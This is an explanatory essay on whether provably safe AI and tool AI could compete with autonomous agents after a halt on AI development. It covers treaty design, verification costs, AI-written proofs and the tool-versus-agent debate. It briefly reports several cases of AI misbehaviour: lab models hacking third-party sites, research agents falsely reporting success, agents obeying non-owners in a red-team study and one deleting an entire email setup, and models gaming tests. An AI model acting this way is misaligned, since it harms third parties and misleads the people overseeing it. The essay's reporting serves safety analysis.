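# Could guaranteed-safe and tool AI compete with unrestricted AI agents after a development halt?

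## What would a halt produce, and how could it end?

A development halt is an enforced stop to building more capable general AI, meant to last until stated safety conditions are met. Most people who propose one fear that developers will soon build AI that outperforms humans at everything and that nobody can control. Most would let much of today's AI keep running and use the time to build safer systems that either carry a mathematical safety guarantee or remain tools under human direction. After the halt, those systems might have to compete with unrestricted agents, meaning AI that plans and acts on its own, with no required guarantee and no imposed limit on its autonomy. No government has tried such a halt, so the evidence about that competition is indirect, such as the record of mathematically verified software and the markets for safety-critical products.

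As of December 2026, agents are already in wide use and no halt is in force, though the leading laboratories are discussing a joint slowdown. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that some of their internal models had hacked third-party sites. Both companies paused training on their new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. Both endorsed coordinated pacing of AI development, but neither began a formal pause. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause, arguing that China would not join it. World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing the same month. Anthony Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed their calls but asked for practical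 solutions.

### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted the articles of an agreement for a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China whose members would neither build artificial superintelligence nor let anyone else build it. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

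Their main mechanism is a compute threshold, a legal limit on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the model performs well. The arithmetic can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

| Training run | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
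| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring, approved methods only, and written consent from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban would constrain developers immediately. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that August, used about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities rather than the computation used to train them, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

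To enforce the limit, states would keep every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an undeclared cluster of the permitted size would be a poor way to break the ban.

Limits on computation would weaken over time if research continued freely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. After five years at that rate, a training run just under the limit would match one that used about 240 times as much computation today. Governments would therefore also restrict research into better general training methods, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate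 modelling, and robots for specific tasks, would remain unrestricted.

Existing models would keep running during a halt, because the controls target training. Scher and colleagues want services such as ChatGPT to continue in their existing versions. A halt that began now would therefore leave today's agents at work, with roughly their present abilities. Such a halt would be harder to run than the one they had in mind in 2025, when they judged that using existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence. Once models can speed it up, governments have to police use as well as training, which they expect to be much more difficult.

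A new general-purpose system would be hard to develop during the halt, even if its makers could prove it safe. The coalition's technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director judges safe, though either the US or China could veto an exemption. A narrow medical model clearly fits that list. Exempting a large general system with a safety guarantee would depend on the director's judgment, and research into the training methods behind it might itself be restricted. By default, the MIRI halt would therefore produce a lot of narrow AI, while anything broader would have to be specifically allowed.

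### Conditions for lifting it

The draft treaty has no end date. The parties would review it every three years, and any amendment would need the consent of both the US and China. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. If it then worked toward superintelligence, the others could still act against it, using force as a last resort.

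The conditions for lifting the restrictions stand in the argument around the draft, outside its articles on revision and duration. Scher and colleagues suggest these, and leave the details open to debate:

- a strong field of alignment research (the effort to make AI pursue the goals that people intend) with a years-long record of solving its problems;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
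- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add demands about unemployment or the concentration of power. All this could take decades. An earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), had a single, looser condition for lifting a halt: humanity must have "justified confidence" that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe. Barnett and Scher allow for a wait of years, decades or centuries, during which the range of permitted AI would widen as understanding improved.

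The public campaign for a prohibition has shorter conditions for lifting it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. Their text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. The signatories want the prohibition to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

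*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, includes a US poll in which 64% wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, who sees the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures and not as a ban in the usual sense.

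The statement doesn't specify how to test whether any of these conditions has been met. It names no body to certify a scientific consensus and no level of support that would count as buy-in. The conditions all concern the safety of advanced AI and its effects on society. None requires that safer systems be able to compete with unrestricted agents, so a halt could end as its designers hoped without establishing whether they can.

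### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed-safe AI as AI with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails.

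In one of their examples, a language model translates a program from C, an older programming language, into Rust, a newer one. The specification requires the new program to do what the old one did and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model covers the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The verifier has to prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of them. Nobody needs to understand the inner workings of the language model, because the proof concerns its output.

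A guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as its world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate with a calculation. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a system provably meets its specification for n steps within the model. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and about 37% after 10,000.

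A program with known inputs is a small, closed system, so ε can be tiny. But to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, its makers would need a formal definition of harm and a very detailed model of the world in which people act on the advice. In a position paper, Dalrymple and colleagues nonetheless forecast that their approach could plausibly work "while remaining competitive with AI systems without such guarantees".

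### Tool AI

Tool AI is defined by what a system can do, whether or not it has a safety proof. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre uses the term full artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that combines all three at or above the level of top human experts, and wants governments to prevent such systems. Tool AI does not combine all three at that level, and it stays under human control.

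The chapter on alternatives to AGI, also online as Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, gives examples of systems that have mainly one of the three properties. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general and little else. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is highly capable in one narrow field. Systems with two of the three properties are more useful and more risky. They include general, intelligent "oracles" that answer questions but take no action. Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed to explain and predict without goals of its own, would be close to these. Aguirre does not claim that tools are inherently safe, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

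Guaranteed-safe AI and tool AI overlap but are different categories. Dalrymple and colleagues describe systems built around an AI agent, including self-driving cars and household robots, which act without a person approving every move. A research assistant that only answers questions is a tool even if nobody has proved anything about it. Where a tool has some autonomy, Aguirre asks for guarantees in which its makers state the probability of failure and justify that figure.

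Guaranteed-safe AI and tool AI therefore have different handicaps. A guarantee brings verification overhead (extra money, extra time and lost performance) but can leave a system free to act. A tool may need no proof, but a person has to direct it.

### Three endings

How safer systems would compete with unrestricted agents depends on how the halt ends. If governments lift every limit, anyone could build unrestricted agents. Makers of guaranteed-safe systems and tool AI would then have to compete for users against developers who avoid the expense of proving safety and whose agents act without waiting for human decisions.

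Governments might instead move to licensing and allow more capable systems only with a safety guarantee. The halt would in effect continue indefinitely for unrestricted agents. Lawful buyers could not choose them, so competition would depend more on enforcement than on price or speed. Much of what proponents of a halt want is consistent with licensing. The monitored global project and the misuse controls on MIRI's list would presumably outlast the halt. Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers of sufficiently risky systems to demonstrate safety, a standard they compare to the one for aircraft and nuclear plants. Aguirre would require extensive guarantees before anyone developed or deployed the most capable systems.

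The agreement might also collapse before its conditions hold. Scher and colleagues see threats from countries outside the agreement and from secret projects run by member states. They write that suspicion alone could undo it, because leaders who fear a hidden project may weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

A halt could collapse, and arms control offers precedents. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had unlimited duration, but the US left it in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. After a collapse, developers of unrestricted agents could draw on an overhang, the unused hardware and know-how that build up during a halt. Makers of safer systems would have to be ready to compete on an unplanned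 date.

### What competing means

Competitiveness has four parts, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. One part is capability, the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do. In his chapter, Aguirre is optimistic that tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI.

The cost of a guaranteed-safe system includes checking it as well as building and running it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that strong guarantees are very burdensome to obtain today, even for fairly simple properties of software, because the work takes highly specialised labour. They expect AI to automate much of it.

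Requiring a person to approve each step limits how quickly a system can turn a request into a finished result. Aguirre accepts that curing diseases would take longer with tool AI than with AGI, and considers this a real drawback.

Adoption is what people and institutions choose to use. It depends on the other three but also on law, liability and trust. Aguirre expects scientists and doctors to want powerful tools, but also describes a strong commercial incentive toward autonomy, because companies pursuing AGI hope to capture a share of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual output by automating human labour. A tool that needs an operator saves less of that labour. But a verified code translator might still win the contract to rewrite an air-traffic control system, where a single missed bug could kill people, even if it handled fewer programs, cost more and ran more slowly than an unverified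 one.

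## What does a safety guarantee cost?

A safety guarantee requires developers to write a specification, build a world model, find a proof and check it, and the finished system then has to run within the limits that the proof imposes. Finding the proof used to be the most expensive step because it took years of scarce expert labour. By mid-2026, AI could do much of that work. For an AI system that acts in the open world, the specification and the world model are now harder to produce than the proof.

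### From specification to daily use

A specification is easy to write for a closed task and very hard for an open one. Engineers routinely specify that a drone's controller must keep it inside a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0 (none at all) to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties reach level 3. For a vague idea such as harm, people usually specify a measurable stand-in, but a capable system that optimises for the stand-in may find ways to satisfy it while still causing harm. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts sometimes avoids the problem. For example, a rule that a car must not hit anyone doesn't require a formal account of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

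Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller. For a system that deals with people or an economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning will have to produce the model. They suggest treating human behaviour as a set of possibilities, so that the verifier checks the system against everything a person might do. The modeller then doesn't have to predict what people will do, but the larger the set, the fewer of the system's actions the verifier can approve.

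Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is routine. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that found it.

Running the system burdens its users. In this design, a verifier must approve each output before it takes effect. It blocks dangerous actions, but also harmless ones whose safety it cannot establish. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps, independently of one another, a 50-step task runs without interruption about 60% of the time. If it blocks 5%, the figure is about 8%. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor to detect signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup system that can take over, because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, cannot be switched off safely.

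The field only has to produce proof tools, libraries of proved facts and shared specifications once. Each new system needs its own proofs, which must be redone when somebody changes the system. The world model needs updating as the world changes, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. The system also needs monitoring, refuses some requests and runs more slowly for as long as it operates.

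### What seL4 and CompCert cost

The most detailed cost records come from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls access to the hardware and keeps programs apart). In 2009 its developers finished proving that its C code does what its specification requires. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, puts the proof at 200,000 lines for a kernel of 8,700 lines. Printed out, it would make a stack about half a metre high. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, added up the work:

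| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the C code meets the specification | 11 |
| Later security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |

Proving the kernel correct took about nine times as much effort as building it. Almost half of that effort went into reusable tools, so Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take 6 person-years. Kernel and proof together would take 8 person-years, twice their estimate for an ordinary kernel with no assurance. The cost per line would fall from $362 to $127. At the time, the industry's rule of thumb for a weaker grade of security certification was about $1,000 a line, so a buyer who already needed certified software could have found the proof cheap. Earlier use of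 the kernel had turned up 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144.

The cost also depends on how far the guarantee extends into the lower levels of the software. A member of the team wrote in microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) that stopping the proof at an intermediate version in a higher-level language would have saved about a third of the effort.

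The effort needed to verify later changes varies greatly. A local optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. One new feature added less than 5% to the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof. Repairing them took a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. In return, the developers no longer had to fix ordinary implementation bugs.

The verified kernel is also somewhat slower than it could be. Its fastest way to pass a message takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the best unverified version. Klein and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but the gains are not always worth the work. The slowdown is much smaller than in the 1970s, when researchers at UCLA simplified a kernel to verify it and made it about ten times slower.

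Guarantees about timing are more wasteful. The longest delay the team observed before seL4 responded to an interrupt was 95 microseconds, but the lowest limit they could guarantee was 481 microseconds. An engineer who needs certainty has to plan for a delay about five times as long as any the team measured.

CompCert, a verified compiler, translates C into machine code with a proof that the machine code behaves as the C program requires. According to its manual, the compiled code runs about 10% slower than code from GCC, a standard free compiler, at GCC's first level of optimisation, and about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. The slowdown is greater for programs with a lot of matrix arithmetic, which is most of what a neural network computes. About 90% of the compiler's algorithms have proofs. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022)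 traces how wrong code could still arise, including through errors in the mathematical models of the source and target languages.

Whether a 10% loss of speed matters depends on what the buyer would otherwise use. According to *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021), some makers of safety-critical systems switch off nearly all optimisation in an ordinary compiler to make certification easier. For them, CompCert produces faster code than the compiler it would replace. In less critical products, the moderate speed of its code puts users off. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, reports in *Formally verified compilation* that one customer, the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen, had a calculated processor load about 28% lower with CompCert than with its conventional compiler.

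Nobody has a comparable proof for a large neural network. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned survey from Delegation Risk Framework, puts the limit at around a million neurons, in specialised cases and for narrow properties such as stability under small changes to the input. Large language models have billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that connect the neurons). In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully.

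Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, described a way around this in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool extracts the algorithm that a network has learned, rewrites it as ordinary code and proves the code correct. His example was a network that adds numbers, which he called a toy. The more general approach is to verify each output instead of the network, as with the code translator.

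### Spreading the cost over many systems

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers could spread much of the cost over time. Thorough testing has to start again with every new AI system, which tempts developers to cut corners. But they write that once a field has satisfactory specifications and verification methods that scale, each new system could cost much less to verify.

A simple inequality gives the conditions under which this works. A guarantee pays for itself when

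F/N + m < p × L

where F is the fixed cost of the tools and shared specifications, N is the number of systems that share them and m is the extra cost for each system. On the other side, p is the reduction in the probability of a failure and L is the loss that the failure would cause.

Suppose F = $100 million, N = 1,000 and m = $50,000. The guarantee then adds $150,000 to the cost of each system, which equals the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing $15 million. A maker of power-grid controllers could easily lose $15 million, but a maker of spelling checkers could not. If only ten systems share the fixed cost, each must bear about $10 million, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk repays that only if the potential loss is at least about $1 billion.

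Reuse did not make m small for seL4. The cost per line implies roughly $140,000 a person-year, so the 6 person-years of proof for each additional kernel would cost about $830,000. Even with free tools, a guarantee that removed a 1% risk would pay for itself only if the loss exceeded $83 million. For an AI system, m would also include monitoring, repeated verification, and the value lost when the system refuses work or does it slowly. A developer will count only the part of L that it has to bear, which depends on liability and insurance.

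There is good evidence that related proofs can share work. A later security proof for seL4, which shows that programs cannot alter data without authority, took only 7.4 person-months because it built on the existing correctness proof. Klein and colleagues estimate that it would have taken about ten times as long from scratch. Iris, a framework for proving properties of programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, supports verification work on programming languages, file storage and distributed systems.

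Sharing becomes harder when the parts come from different projects. The seL4 team once tried compiling its kernel, which has a proof, with CompCert, a compiler that has its own. According to a post on the project's forum, *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, the kernel ran more slowly and the proofs did not combine into a single guarantee. CompCert's proofs use a different logic, and the team could not be certain that both projects made the same assumptions about the C language. The team relies instead on a separate proof about the compiled program.

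N therefore includes only systems similar enough to share a specification, world model and logic. Makers of DNA synthesisers could share a rule against producing listed pathogens, but a household robot and a code translator would have little in common beyond the proof tools.

### AI-written proofs

Until recently, AI proved only a fraction of the theorems in a typical software project. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists eight systems from 2019 to 2026 with success rates between 12% and 48%, mostly on simpler programs than those Iris handles. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., February 2026) reported 53.88% in one test of its own system, which was built around seL4's proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) still used an seL4 theorem to illustrate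 where language models struggled.

General coding agents were already doing better with some human help. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proved a compiler transformation correct. Researchers guided it in ordinary language and reviewed the result, but wrote none of the formal proof.

In July Kan and colleagues removed the human guidance. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the core of Iris and asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to write new ones. The agent had no internet access and could not look up the old proofs. A proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, either accepted each proof or reported exactly where it failed, and the agent could retry up to 30 times. It proved every lemma in about 380 hours of model time, 79% of them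 on the first attempt. It also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, a different proof assistant.

AI provers are now just as strong in mathematics. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prover called Aleph solved 99.4% of PutnamBench, a set of university-level competition problems, at an average cost of $68 per problem.

The saving in expert labour is clearer than the saving in money. Xu and colleagues cite a cheaper but weaker prover that solved 54% of PutnamBench and costs $12.60 a problem on average. The seL4 proof involves about 70,000 goals, or 140,000 counting every revision in the project's history. At $12.60 each, they would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million in fees. The original proof took 11 person-years, which comes to about $1.5 million at the project's own rate. AI at that price would therefore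 save little money, but it would replace experts who are very hard to hire. Prices are falling, however. The agent that Xu and colleagues built cut fees by a factor of 2.3 to 4.7 compared with a rival from Amazon on problems that both could solve.

### What cheap proofs leave expensive

AI can write proofs without supervision because a proof assistant rejects every wrong one. No equivalent check exists for a specification, so if it permits something harmful, the system can satisfy it and still do harm. The seL4 team acknowledged in Klein et al. (2009) that their proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. Kan and colleagues left the human-written statements and definitions in place and asked the agent to write only the proofs.

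This limit hardly matters for a kernel. The specifications took half a person-year out of about 20, so automating the proofs removes nearly all the cost of verifying it. For an AI system that gives medical advice, the specifications would probably take most of the work. In the illustration above, cutting the extra cost per system to zero would still leave $100,000 each for the shared specification and world model. If the world model is poor, p stays small no matter how cheap the proof is.

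In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, which match the physical world only roughly. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not bring down the Perseverance Mars lander, but nobody proved that it would land. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so a perfect software proof would not reduce the other 80%. In the inequality, p can be no larger than the risk that the proof covers.

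Dickson also considers the most worrying threats too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed data about the body's initial state, which nobody can collect.

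Dickson thinks AI will help with proofs but sees much less evidence that it will help with modelling. That help may come only with superintelligence, which would be too late. Dickson's last objection is that a customer who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot tell whether the proof describes the system they are actually using. Confirming that would take continuous inspection of hardware and software.

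A reply published with Dickson's essay objects that the essay attacks the most ambitious proposals and overlooks narrower ones. The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues does not depend on simulating whole bodies. Their nearer-term examples include a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Engineers can also design a system from the start so that its safety can be proved, as the seL4 team did when they changed their code to suit the proof.

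Dalrymple and colleagues had already offered two answers to the problem of complexity. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a doubtful model yields a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. Second, if an AI can carry out elaborate plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. The second answer implies only that the AI can predict the world. People also need a model they can inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict.

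Hatfield-Dodds doubts that a separate world model helps much, because somebody still has to show that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but calls it "uncompetitive" as a replacement for generally capable AI, since hand-written logic won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best.

Dickson's argument is strong against guarantees about open-ended outcomes but much weaker against guarantees about software, access controls or a fixed list of forbidden outputs. Guaranteed-safe products could therefore compete soon in those narrower markets. A general assistant with a meaningful guarantee against harm is not close, and making proofs easier to produce will not be enough to achieve it.

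### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the main public test of this approach, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine-learning capabilities the approach needed, but it cancelled that part of the programme after funding teams to prepare full proposals.

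Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview. Each leading model of the previous year had exceeded expectations, and many of the capabilities the new organisation was meant to develop now seemed likely to "come online soon by default". Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would find no team worth funding. ARIA instead put its effort into an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to produce verified software and hardware.

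ARIA later dropped a planned round of industrial applications too, and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme was meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much safer than general chat access. ARIA changed course because that plan assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, which it now regards as false. The new focus also makes verification more economical, because a firewall is far easier to specify than good medical advice.

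The pivot can be read as encouraging for guaranteed-safe AI, because its makers get better provers from every new frontier model without paying to develop them. Laboratories benefit too, since they can train models on tasks from ARIA's toolkit. A model can pass an ordinary software test by handling only the cases the test covers, but a proof has to hold for every case, so training against a proof checker is harder to game.

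On the other reading, the safer approach now depends on the development that a halt would stop. Kan and colleagues found signs of this when they compared models. Kimi K2.6, an open model, matched Claude Opus 4.7 on 40 lemmas with short proofs, though it took about seven times as long. Kimi often failed on proofs longer than about fifty lines, while Opus could write correct proofs of more than two hundred lines.

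Both readings are right, but one applies to proofs and the other to world models. Existing AI models already provide much of what guaranteed-safe AI needs for proofs, and they would keep running under a halt like MIRI's. If the coalition allowed it, developers might also train a specialised prover limited to mathematics and computer science, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose. But if building world models takes more capable AI than exists today, a halt would remove the help that ARIA is counting on. If development continued instead, the makers of unrestricted agents would get the same improved AI without having to provide a guarantee.

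## What does an AI system lose by not acting on its own?

A tool loses time whenever a person has to approve or carry out what it proposes, and the loss grows as AI gets faster. It is less clear that a tool must also be less intelligent. Much of AI's recent progress came from training models by trial and error, but people can still use a model trained this way as a tool. Bengio's Scientist AI would give up this kind of training as well as acting on its own, and its developers have not yet shown how much capability it would lose without the training.

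### Tools as the default

The argument goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation that later became MIRI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that he thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the same route and then drive it. In almost all software, the calculation and the action are separate steps, so programmers can keep the first and leave out the second. Karnofsky concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

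Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that most software acts without human approval. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. Programmers involve a person only when the person's advice is worth the delay, and usually it isn't.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could judge the advice of a very capable tool. When a chess program recommends a move, the full reason may be a tree of billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer drug, a doctor can't tell by reading it whether the protein will fold as predicted. If people approve such plans on trust, their approval delays the work without making it much safer.

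Karnofsky's picture fitted the first few years of general AI fairly well. The chatbots released from late 2022 answered questions and left the user to act. Tools were possible, as Karnofsky thought, but they did not remain the default, because developers then gave the same kind of model a web browser, a code editor and permission to work for hours. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a commercial reason for this change: users want agents.

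### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. Agents do more because no person has to carry out each step, and they become more intelligent because they choose their own data, computations and experiments.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law from computer engineering, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slowest remaining part takes up most of the time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, infinitely fast software would only double its speed. People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, good players used to improve on their programs' choices. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some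 as trivial as a misplaced click.

The argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some information is far more useful than the rest. Suppose a material fails at some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to find that temperature to the nearest degree. Testing at random would take about a thousand tries. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start in the middle, halve the remaining range with each test and finish in ten.

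Gwern finds similar gains throughout machine learning. A neural network does better if it can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to work on a hard case and which examples to learn from next. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that those games did not contain. These methods make a system harder to build and often more expensive to train, as Gwern admits, but the advantage probably grows with bigger computers and harder problems.

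Most of these choices, however, are carried out entirely inside the computer. A network that decides which part of an image to examine, or a Go program that plays itself, needs no authority over anything outside it. In the materials test, a tool could pick the same ten temperatures if a technician ran the furnace. Karnofsky had suggested much the same for data collection, with the tool proposing what to collect and people deciding. This would be slower but no less accurate. The loss of intelligence becomes serious where learning takes more real-world actions than people can carry out, as when a robot arm has to fail thousands of times before it can grip an object.

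### Where the intelligence comes from

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak compared the models behind chatbots to a forklift, which has no plans of its own but lets its driver outlift a champion strongwoman. In his view, the models' intelligence comes from learning to predict how a text continues, while a person or a small amount of extra training provides the direction. He estimated that the text predictor accounted for 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5. A model that had to act and wait for a reward before each adjustment could never make the trillions of adjustments that large-scale prediction involves.

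Barak therefore expected tools and agents to specialise. Agents would drive cars and trade shares, but most of their intelligence would come from a large predictor that takes no actions. Barak did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards good results, has become much more important since then. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that reinforcement learning alone had raised its base model's score on a demanding American high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at about $0.3 million, compared with roughly $5.6 million for the base model. Prediction still used most of the computation, as Barak had said. But spending about 5% more had more than quadrupled the score, so the share of computation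 used for each kind of training is a poor measure of how much it adds to a model's abilities.

This supports Gwern on training, but it doesn't settle the question for tools. R1 is a tool when somebody asks it a maths question and reads the answer. A rule against autonomous action restricts how people use a model, but the model keeps what it learned by trial and error. Under a halt like MIRI's, tools built on existing models would start out as intelligent as agents built on the same models. The tools would fall behind later if the agents kept learning from their work and the tools could not.

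Agents have also taken on work that nobody could supervise step by step. Copying each of Claude Code's 4,257 Iris proofs into the proof assistant just once, at two minutes each, would have taken a person 142 hours. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes systems that form hypotheses, run the experiments in automated laboratories, process the results and begin again. This is close to what Gwern predicted. ARIA calls these systems AI Scientists, but they are agents and are unrelated to Bengio's Scientist AI.

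The agents of early 2026 were still unreliable. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes autonomous research agents that reported success after their experiments had plainly failed. In his newsletter *Import AI 447*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises a study in which 20 researchers spent a couple of weeks trying to mislead agents that had their own email accounts and control of a computer. The agents carried out many requests from people who were not their owners. One agent was repeatedly asked to delete a single email and deleted its whole local email setup. A person approving each step could easily have caught that mistake.

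### How Scientist AI is meant to work

A narrow tool is safe partly because it knows about only one field, whereas Scientist AI would know about many. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, say that an agent needs intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning the ability to affect the world. Their system would have intelligence but no goals or affordances. It could answer questions about medicine, economics or the behaviour of other AIs, much like a general chatbot, but it would not prefer one outcome to another.

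Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in three stages.

The developers would first rewrite the training data. An ordinary language model trained on "this supplement cures arthritis" learns that people write such sentences. Scientist AI would receive a record that a particular source made this claim on a particular date. It would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true, and would use that estimate to help explain why the source made it. Only measurements, completed computations and proved statements would be entered as facts. This is meant to keep the system from absorbing human motives, such as self-preservation, along with human knowledge.

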